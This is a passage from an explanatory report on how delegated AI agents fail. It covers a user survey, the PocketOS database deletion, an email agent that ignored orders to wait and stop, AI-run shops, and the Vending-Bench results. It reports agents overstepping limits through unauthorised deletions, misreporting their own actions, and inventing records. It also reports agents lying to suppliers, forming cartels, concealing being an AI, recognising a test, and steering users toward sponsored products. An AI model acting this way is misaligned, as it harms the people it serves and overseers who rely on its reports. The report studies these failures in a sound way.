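In the last two examples, the people harmed were diners and support customers, who had not delegated anything. MANDATE defines failure by the expectations of the person who delegated the task. That suits a personal assistant but is too narrow for a company's agent, since a shop pleased with its fast ticket times might never report a failure.

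### What users notice and remember

Reddit posts can show that a failure happens, but not reliably how common it is, because people mostly post about things that annoyed or startled them. To estimate how common each failure is, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users of agents in July and August 2026. Participants first described, from memory, a time when an agent had fallen short. Each then read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 categories. For each one, they said whether they had experienced that kind of failure and rated on five-point scales how serious it was and how easy it was to notice. Each category received between 14 and 17 ratings.

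Without prompting, only 36 of the 73 participants recalled a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. When participants were shown scenarios, at least one person had experienced each category. Of the 16 people asked about flattery and excessive apology, 13 had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted. How often people recalled a failure had almost no relationship to how often they recognised it (the rank correlation was −0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one). How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relationship to recognition either (0.03). The shares in the table are therefore not estimates of how often each failure happens. A bank that asked its customers only whether their agents had ever failed would also get a poor count.

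Participants rated bypassing a security control as the most serious failure, at 4.24 out of 5, followed by exposing information at 4.14. They rated needless requests for permission (1.93) and agents misdescribing their own tools (1.83) as the least serious. Participants tended to think that more serious failures were harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between severity and noticeability. Acting without permission and misreporting completed work were both among the serious, hard-to-notice failures. This is a problem for any arrangement that relies on the principal to notice failures.

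Nearly half of the ratings came from people who had never experienced the failure they were rating. They rated failures more serious and harder to notice than people with experience did, so some of the correlation may reflect imagination. Imagination is unlikely to explain all of it, because people who had not experienced a failure but considered it plausible rated it only about 0.6 points more serious, while the most and least serious categories differ by 2.4 points. There is also a bias in the other direction, since people can only report failures they noticed. Only 1 of 14 participants had experienced an agent exposing information, but others may have had data leaked without finding out.

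Among participants who had experienced a failure, the most common long-term remedy was changing the agent's instructions, at 36% of the remedies they described. Those who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions. Restricting permissions may be the better remedy, because in both of the incidents described below the agent already had an instruction that should have prevented the damage.

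Researchers have paid little attention to some of the most common failures. Mittal and colleagues looked for signs of an established research field, such as surveys, benchmarks and workshops, and found 214, of which only 20 concerned agents acting for a user. Eleven of 17 participants had seen an agent keep running without making progress, but the search found only three papers on preventing this, none of them about delegated agents. Research on information exposure was far more mature. Mittal and colleagues do not conclude that research attention should depend only on how common a failure is, which seems right, since a data leak can do much more harm than lost time.

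### Changes over time and limits of the sample

Over the 18 months of Reddit posts, adherence failures, such as ignoring instructions, fell from 31.4% to 20.7% of all reported failures. Termination and resource failures, such as continuing to run without making progress, rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions and that users responded by delegating longer tasks, which leave more room for waste.

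This is plausible, but the figures are shares of all complaints. If complaints about waste grow, the share about ignored instructions falls even if agents ignore instructions as often as before. Nobody knows how many tasks these users delegated, so the posts cannot show whether agents became more reliable per task.

The sample also leans heavily towards programming. Two forums, one for users of Anthropic's models and one for people who run models on their own computers, supplied 57% of the posts. The researchers looked for forums about administrative work and other uses, but found only small, largely inactive ones. Of the survey participants, 45% were software engineers, 32% were researchers and two-thirds were aged 25 to 34. Most used agents many times a day.

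Programmers can often discard an agent's work and start again. Two participants quoted in the paper did so, and rated the failure as slight or not serious. But someone whose agent has paid the wrong supplier or cancelled a booking must ask the other party to reverse it. The 23 kinds of failure probably carry over to banking, shops and buildings, since none is specific to code. The share of failures in each kind may not, and the severity ratings are probably too mild for actions that affect other people.

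### The PocketOS database

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a programming agent deleted the company's production database, the live one those firms depended on. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent was Cursor, a popular programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.

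The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. When it found a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then deleted the volume with a single request to Railway, which took nine seconds.

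The agent's mandate covered a task in staging, but its token let it do almost anything in PocketOS's Railway account. PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains. Crane blamed Railway, writing that "every token is effectively root", meaning that it has unlimited permissions. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that customers could already create tokens limited to a single project, but conceded that the process did not make this choice obvious and that the easiest route gave the token more power than the job needed. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the older interface that the agent used deleted it immediately.

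Crane discovered the loss quickly and publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. On Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of them. PocketOS's most recent usable backup was three months old, because Railway stored a volume's ordinary backups inside that volume. Crane restored that copy and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

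On Sunday Railway recovered the missing data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive said this took 30 minutes once the two had made contact. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Railway now delays every deletion for 48 hours, whichever interface the request comes through. On Saturday Crane had described the loss of three months of records, but the incident turned out to be a disruption of about two days, although the rental firms still had a chaotic weekend.

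In MANDATE's terms, the main failure was taking a serious step without asking. Crane argues that the agent also broke its explicit rules, but the rule it quoted afterwards prohibited destructive *git* commands, which alter a project's recorded history of code changes, and deleting a volume at a hosting company is not a git command. A sensible person would have seen that the same caution applied, but principals seldom think to write down such expectations.

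Crane's title refers to a message in which the agent, when Crane asked it to explain itself, said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence about the cause, because the model wrote the explanation after the event, and one of the most common complaints about agents in the Reddit posts is that they misreport their own actions. The request that Railway received is much better evidence of what the agent did, though it does not show why.

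### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was running the AI agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini. The agent had managed a small test inbox well for weeks, and Tom's Hardware reports that she was having it archive old email in some of her accounts. She then asked it to check her real inbox "too" and suggest what to archive or delete. Willison (2026) reproduces her instruction, which ended "don't action until I tell you to".

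The agent was only supposed to read that inbox and make recommendations, but its access also allowed it to delete messages. It started trashing and archiving messages in bulk, and one of its commands targeted everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of mail to keep. Yue saw this on her phone and at 6:00 pm asked what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, without effect. She then ran to the Mac mini and shut down the agent's processes.

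Yue attributes the failure to compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a shorter summary. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she says the summary left out her instruction to wait. Other users have reported losing context in the same way. The cause is still uncertain. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and she thought she might have missed something.

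Her orders to stop failed for a more mundane reason, their wording. PC Gamer quotes a reply telling Yue that the word "stop" by itself would have aborted the agent's work. She had written "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". OpenClaw (2026) added "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW" to its list of stop commands in version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after her post.

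The agent later said it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. Neither The Daily Star nor Windows Central reports how many Yue recovered. The agent's commands were searching Gmail, which normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days and archived ones indefinitely, so she could probably have restored most of them.

Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", because weeks of success with the test inbox had made her overconfident. If compaction was the cause, the test could not have revealed the problem, because the small inbox never filled the model's memory. A trial on a dozen invoices could similarly mislead a company about an agent that will later process thousands.

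When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. Her question had just repeated the instruction, so the reply does not show that the agent still had it while deleting her mail, and does not disprove her explanation. The agent also said it had saved a hard rule to its memory, requiring it to show a plan and get approval before acting. A saved rule is less likely than a chat message to vanish when a session grows long, but the model may still fail to follow it, as Crane found with the safety rules in PocketOS's project files.

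## AI agents running shops

In a standing delegation, a principal gives an agent a goal, a budget or other resources, and continuing discretion over how to use them. Looking after an inbox, as Summer Yue's agent did for weeks with its test account, is a standing delegation because it has no set end, unlike booking a train ticket. Running a shop is a clear commercial example. The agent decides what to sell, what to charge, whom to buy from and how to deal with past mistakes.

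AP2's conditions for repeat payments come close to giving an agent standing authority to spend, but each purchase still has to match rules written in advance, and "make a profit" can't be written as a rule that a payment system could check.

Errors in a single task usually come to light when the task ends, but *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on simulated vending businesses, points out that a seller's decisions go on affecting stock and cash long afterwards. Suppose a shop sells five candles a week and its agent orders 15 a week at $8 each. After one week, the surplus has cost $80. After three months, it has cost about $1,040, the storeroom contains 130 spare candles, and the shop has less money for goods that people want. A limit of $150 per order would have allowed all of these orders, since each cost $120. A spending limit also doesn't help when the agent gives goods away or sells them below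 cost.

Limited memory adds to the problem. An agent that works for months will accumulate more information than its model can hold at once, as Yue's may have done in her real inbox, so it relies on notes and records. A false note or a forgotten rule can then distort every later decision until somebody corrects it.

### Project Vend's first phase

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 3.7. It was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

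Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the tools available to Claudius, the AI agent running the shop. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change checkout prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It also had an email tool for contacting wholesalers and asking for physical help, but the emails were not real. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and its staff also restocked the shop.

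Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused requests for dangerous goods, but it ran the shop badly. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted them too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Its steepest loss came from buying many metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid.

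The discounts are the clearest example of how errors build up. Employees talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, and it then let other people use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

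On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, a person who does not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When Anthropic's staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send a string of emails to the company's security team. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with security that never took place, where it had supposedly learned that it was all an April Fool's joke. It went back to selling snacks afterwards, and Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode. For an agent that depends on its own notes, the invented meeting is more worrying than the claim about the blazer, which staff could see and correct.

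### Why the shop recovered

The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared in the second phase. By then, Claudius had expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to New York and London. Anthropic had changed many things at once and kept changing them, so nobody can say how much each change helped, though the case is stronger for some changes than for others.

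**Procedures** have the best case for having improved Claudius's performance. Anthropic prompted Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting either. Its prices and promised waits then increased, as one would expect if the checks were working. The checks also addressed the mistake behind the cube losses, which was quoting prices without research.

Better records helped the procedures work. The inventory system now showed Claudius what it had paid for each item, and customer-tracking software recorded its orders and contacts. Claudius could also create payment links and collect the money before ordering, which removes one way of losing money regardless of the model's judgement. Anthropic introduced the tools and the procedures together, and a rule to check costs is of little use to an agent that cannot look them up.

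Anthropic also replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The newer models probably account for some of the improvement, because they also did better in Andon Labs' simulated vending business, where the shop's circumstances stayed much the same. With the newer models, Claudius still gave in to determined customers.

Anthropic gave its shop agent, Claudius, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. However, Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up an item's whole price rather than part of it. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic suspects that the business made money in spite of its chief executive,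 and notes that Cash and Claudius shared blind spots because they ran on the same model. Other companies that supervise one agent with another probably face the same risk if both run on the same model.

A third agent, Clothius, designed branded clothing and other merchandise, and many of its products sold at a decent profit. Anthropic credits the clear split between Clothius's job and Claudius's. Tungsten cubes also became easier to sell at a profit once Andon Labs bought a laser engraver.

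Anthropic says it also helped that its staff, who were the customers, had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Some of the recovery may therefore have come from customers losing interest in manipulating the shop, which an ordinary retailer could not count on.

Claudius had no access to a payment interface in either phase and had to go through a human to buy anything, so this safeguard cannot explain the recovery.

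### What better tools did not fix

An Anthropic engineer asked Claudius to agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions to be delivered in January. Both Claudius and Cash were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered the person who made the report a job as a security guard at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the offer was well below California's minimum wage. Another time, an employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive. Claudius eventually announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected to run the business.

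In each case, someone who knew better happened to be reading the conversation. Anthropic thinks many of these problems come from training models to be helpful, which leads them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice.

Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try both set-ups in their newsroom. Futurism writes that the shop started with $1,000, had its own AI chief executive, and went bust after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters also manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock. The phase two improvements seem to have worked for customers acting in good faith, but much less well for people trying to get free things.

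### Andon Market

On 10 April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop on Union Street in San Francisco, run by an agent called Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Unlike Claudius, Luna could spend money itself. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had instructions to make a profit. It designed the brand, chose the stock, commissioned a mural and interviewed job applicants by phone.

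Luna's ordering was erratic. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article relaying the New York Times, describes a constant supply of candles and an order for 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers, which Luna put on sale although they were meant for the staff toilet. Errors in the staff rota closed the shop for several days. The goods had no price tags, so customers had to ask Luna for prices by telephone, such as $28 for a mug.

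Luna also made false statements. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) reports, citing Andon Labs, that Luna told callers it had ordered tea from a particular supplier, although the shop sells no tea. That falsehood may have had no purpose, but Luna chose not to tell job applicants that it was an AI when it judged that this would hurt its chances of hiring, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a digest of Andon Labs' own launch post. It admitted being an AI to one applicant who remarked that its camera was off, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report.

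Bzh.life also reports Luna's estimate that the shop needed about $500 a day, or roughly $15,000 a month, to break even. That looks too low if it refers to sales. Rent takes half of it, and two full-time clerks at the $22 to $24 an hour that Spider's Web reports cost another $7,600 to $8,300 a month, which leaves nothing to pay for the goods.

By September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to an SFGate reporter whom Slashdot quotes. The reporter found the shop empty on a sunny afternoon and wrote that its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. The $60,000 balance may make the shop's finances look better than they were, because five months of rent and two full-time wages come to more than $75,000, before stock, decoration and the AI. Unless sales were much better than the visitors' accounts suggest, Andon Labs was probably paying some of these bills with other money.

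In August, people at Andon Labs dismissed one of Luna's clerks after reviewing Luna's recommendation to do so. Several newspapers treated the episode as a machine firing a human. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, the clerk had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so it kept issuing warnings and arranging training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the clerk was still a good fit. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, commented that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

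### A café in Stockholm and a platform for anyone

Andon Labs next opened a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona. Willison quotes the company's account of the first week, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff said they could not cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona later bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

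The May 2026 PYMNTS headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* suggests strong sales, but not necessarily a profit. A French report, *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises*, attributes early losses at both the café and the San Francisco shop to rent and wages. It adds that results improved with newer models, and that the best models were running the office vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025.

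On 14 September 2026 Andon Labs opened Pion, the software behind these businesses, to outsiders through a waiting list. According to *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), a Russian report, the owner sets a general direction and may intervene at any level. One agent, Andonos, reports to the owner and passes the work to other agents, which have access to email, telephone, a browser and bank accounts. Andon Labs admitted at the launch that the businesses running on Pion still lost money.

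### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs had begun with a simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which put language models in charge of an imaginary vending machine to measure whether they could stay coherent over a long period. Each part of the job was simple, but performance often deteriorated as the run went on. According to the French report on Pion, the best early model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, emailed the FBI to report a financial cybercrime in progress.

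In the current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the machine's spot, finds suppliers by email and moves stock into the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat, others go out of business, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end, and the model's instructions state that nothing else counts.

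Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the models' scores from September and describes their conduct. Some of the evidence on conduct comes from Arena, a version of the benchmark in which several agents run competing vending machines at one location.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
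| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected cartels about 30 times; lied to suppliers; refused refunds |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented one. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. Instructions that reward only the bank balance may encourage lying but do not make it necessary, since the highest scorer never lied.

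Top scores remain far below what a good human player might achieve. On its *Vending-Bench 2* page, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would earn roughly $63,000, about four times the best result. The figure is an estimate of what is possible, not a human's actual result.

The models in the simulations treat suppliers and customers harshly, whereas Claudius gave things away. This may be partly because the models are newer and partly because of their instructions. Claudius also had real customers, who talked to it every day, enjoyed finding out what would work on it, and, unlike simulated customers, could tell their colleagues about a discount code.

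The simulation also leaves out most of a shop's costs. The pitch costs $730 a year, while Andon Market's rent is $90,000. The best score in the table would cover two months of that rent. The simulation has no clerks to pay or schedule. The score excludes the cost of the AI, which was $810 for each simulated year with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. These sums are small next to the simulated profits, but at Andon Market the AI cost more than the shop took in.

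A further difficulty is that models may recognise the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on results from November, Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th after recalling details from the benchmark's paper. Claude treated a supplier's closure as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions, placed orders too small for wholesale prices, and haggled weakly. Its suspicions had some basis, as the rules include cheating suppliers, but its score may reflect how it behaves in a test more than how it would run a shop.

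### How far people still ran these shops

Petersson says these businesses have no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune. Going by reports from Stan, bzh.life and Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), people and Luna divided the work at Andon Market roughly as follows.

| Job | Luna | People |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Chose the opening hours and hired decorators | Andon Labs signed the lease and obtained the permits |
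| Stock and prices | Chose suppliers, placed orders and set prices | Clerks restocked the shelves |
| Sales | Quoted prices and took payments | Clerks greeted customers |
| Rota | Drew it up | Andon Labs discussed staffing changes and arranged pay for cancelled shifts |
| Hiring | Advertised, interviewed and chose | Andon Labs was the legal employer and guaranteed the pay |
| Dismissal | Recommended it | Andon Labs prompted, reviewed and carried it out |

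Luna seems to have had real discretion over stock. A post in its name, *On Running a Real Business*, says that no human approved its orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards in advance. An agent's account of its own work is weak evidence, but Luna's order of toilet-seat covers supports it, because a person checking the orders would surely have stopped that one. A person checking Mona's orders would surely have stopped the eggs too. SFGate's reporter overstated human control in writing that humans had to rubber-stamp any decision Luna made.

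On Mills's scale, Andon Labs was an observer of Andon Market's ordering, whereas people in Project Vend were approvers for every purchase. Andon Labs was much more involved in the dismissal, where it both raised the problem and approved the answer. "Run by AI" therefore fairly describes how Andon Market chose and priced its goods, but it is misleading about how the shop dealt with its staff.

The clerks also exercised judgement that the label does not reflect. Felix Carson told *IEEE Spectrum*, in an interview that Slashdot quotes, "It's almost like I'm running the store." He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because he did not want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. He still called Luna a decent manager, particularly when employees needed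 time off.

The most important human contribution was probably money. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. The founders told Observer that they wanted to find out what the agent could and could not handle, rather than earn retail margins. On either account, Andon Labs could accept losses that would force an ordinary shopkeeper to replace the manager or close, so Luna could keep making mistakes for longer than most owners would allow.

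## Whose interests a shopping or investment agent serves

Claudius, the shop agent in Project Vend, had instructions to make a profit but kept giving in to its customers. An agent that shops for a consumer can similarly end up serving the seller. The consumer is less likely to notice than a shop owner, because they seldom see the options the agent passed over.

### Loyalty, competence and obedience

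An agent is loyal if, whenever its mandate leaves a choice open, it chooses for the benefit of its principal rather than its provider, its deployer, a seller or anyone else, unless the principal has knowingly agreed otherwise. Loyalty differs from competence, which is the ability to find and judge the options, and from obedience, which is keeping to the instructions.

Suppose someone tells an agent to buy good headphones for under $150. If the agent spends $170, it is disobedient. If it buys a mediocre $140 pair because it read only the top search results, it is incompetent. If it buys the same pair because its provider earns a 10% commission on it and nothing on a better $110 pair, it is disloyal. In the last two cases, the agent followed its instructions and the receipt is the same.

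An agent can make an odd purchase and still be loyal to its principal if the principal agreed to it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which agents traded employees' belongings, a woman named Mikaela told her agent that it could buy one thing under $5 as a gift to itself. It bought 19 ping-pong balls, which did not benefit Mikaela, but she had allowed the purchase.

### Agents with a sponsor

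*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, each acting as a booking assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The models' standing instructions encouraged them to favour those airlines but did not require it. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one at roughly twice the price.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users whose messages suggested a privileged background and 49% of those who seemed disadvantaged.

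The sponsored flights cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the others $500 to $700. At the midpoints of these ranges, a sponsored booking costs the traveller an extra $750 and earns the company $135 at a 10% commission, one of the rates Wu and colleagues tried.

The travel blog View from the Wing, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, objects that the models were told to favour sponsors, so the result shows only that "LLMs follow instructions". It adds that the cheapest flight is not always the best, since some travellers would pay more for a better airline. The blog is right that the experiment does not show any real booking site steering its customers. The point about airlines is weaker, because Wu and colleagues picked the sponsors at random for each trial. The instructions also came from the company, so a traveller gains nothing when the agent follows them.

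Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the test on twelve models. Ten were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. These ten recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, and two released in 2026 did so in 81% and 73%. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, the average fell to 1.0%. This remedy takes little effort, and a user could put it in an agent's standing instructions, but it depends on the user suspecting a problem and on the table including the options that matter.

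Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an eBook using either a search engine or a conversation with an AI model. A fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with ordinary search placement and 61.2% of the time when the model tried to persuade them. Most did not detect the steering, and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce it. It is less clear whether the steering harmed them. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, points out that when participants could keep their book or take $1, the persuaded group did not value their books significantly less.

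Li's experiment shows that a sponsor can influence a purchase before the shopper receives a recommendation. For example, two pairs of headphones might have equal battery life, but one is much more comfortable and the other sounds much better. An assistant with a reason to sell the comfortable pair asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares mostly about sound truthfully answers "comfort", so a recommender that has no information about any sponsor picks the comfortable pair, which is the wrong one for that shopper.

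Li had GPT-6 Sol ask the questions in 40 simulated purchases. Neutral questions led to the sponsored product in 40% of cases. When Li told the model to slant its questions, the figure was 70%. When Li only mentioned that the platform would benefit and told the model to stay helpful, it was again 40%. The experiment shows that slanted questions can work, but the shoppers were simulated and every case was a variation on one template, so it does not show whether any shop uses them.

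### Preferences that nobody paid for

Agents without a sponsor also favor some products over others. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose a good product for a typical person. To isolate the effect of each feature, they generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, with random positions and labels and small random changes to prices, ratings and review counts. The table shows how often an agent would choose a product after one change, if it would otherwise choose that product 10% of the time.

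| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label added | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label added | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating raised by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models favoured the top row but differed on the columns. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. Telling the models to ignore position barely helped. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

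Allouah and colleagues also had a second model rewrite one product's description, without inventing features, to appeal to the buying agent. The product's share did not change significantly in three-quarters of cases and rose by 9 to 24 percentage points in the rest.

The "Sponsored" label reduced a product's sales here, whereas most of the models Wu and colleagues tested pushed the sponsored flight. This is probably because the label appeared on a shop's page, as information about a seller, while the flight's sponsorship appeared in the agent's standing instructions, which come from the company that runs the agent.

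The three models are now old, and newer tests suggest that position matters less than it did. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared agents running on five models, over 7,000 sessions, with data on human shoppers. The agents examined more listings than people do, and rank had less effect on which ones they examined. Position affected their final choices mainly when the models ran at low reasoning effort, which is cheaper. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) reports that models recommended the fifth hotel on a list only 3.7 percentage points less often than the first. Most were nearly neutral, though the older Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. These results cast doubt on market models such as the one in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), which assumes that position affects an agent's choice eight to ten times as much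 as differences in quality and price.

Sellers' wording can still be worth a lot of money. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two matched products, added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one, and raised its price until the models chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six of the sentences each led the models to choose the product at least 95% of the time, but the price premium that cancelled the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The strongest sentence would let a seller charge about $21 more for $100 headphones. Most of the models were of GPT-4o's generation, so current agents may be harder to sway.

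The website an item comes from sways current models. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, gave 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers, and let them search the web. They compared items from different sites that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position. All 12 models favoured Walmart and ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

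This preference often outweighed the user's request. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose only one of them. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the model typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, it chose the worse item 2% of the time. Hiding the sites' names weakened the effect. In the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences, so better models may not solve the problem by themselves.

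Song and colleagues suggest that models learn such shortcuts in training and fall back on preconceptions about a site when information is missing. That explanation doesn't involve payment, but a user whose agent keeps booking through the same site cannot tell whether the cause is a learned shortcut or a commercial deal.

### When both sides have agents

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a project led by Microsoft, simulated markets in which customers' agents dealt with the agents of restaurants or building contractors. The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish at a place with live music. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, questioned their agents, received offers and paid for one. The researchers scored each purchase as

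U = V × F − P

where V is the value to the customer of getting what they asked for (set at twice the average price), F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P is the price paid. If a dish costs $11 on average, V is $22. Paying $12 at a restaurant with live music scores 10. Paying $9 at one without it scores −9.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. When the agents searched for themselves, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total score by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

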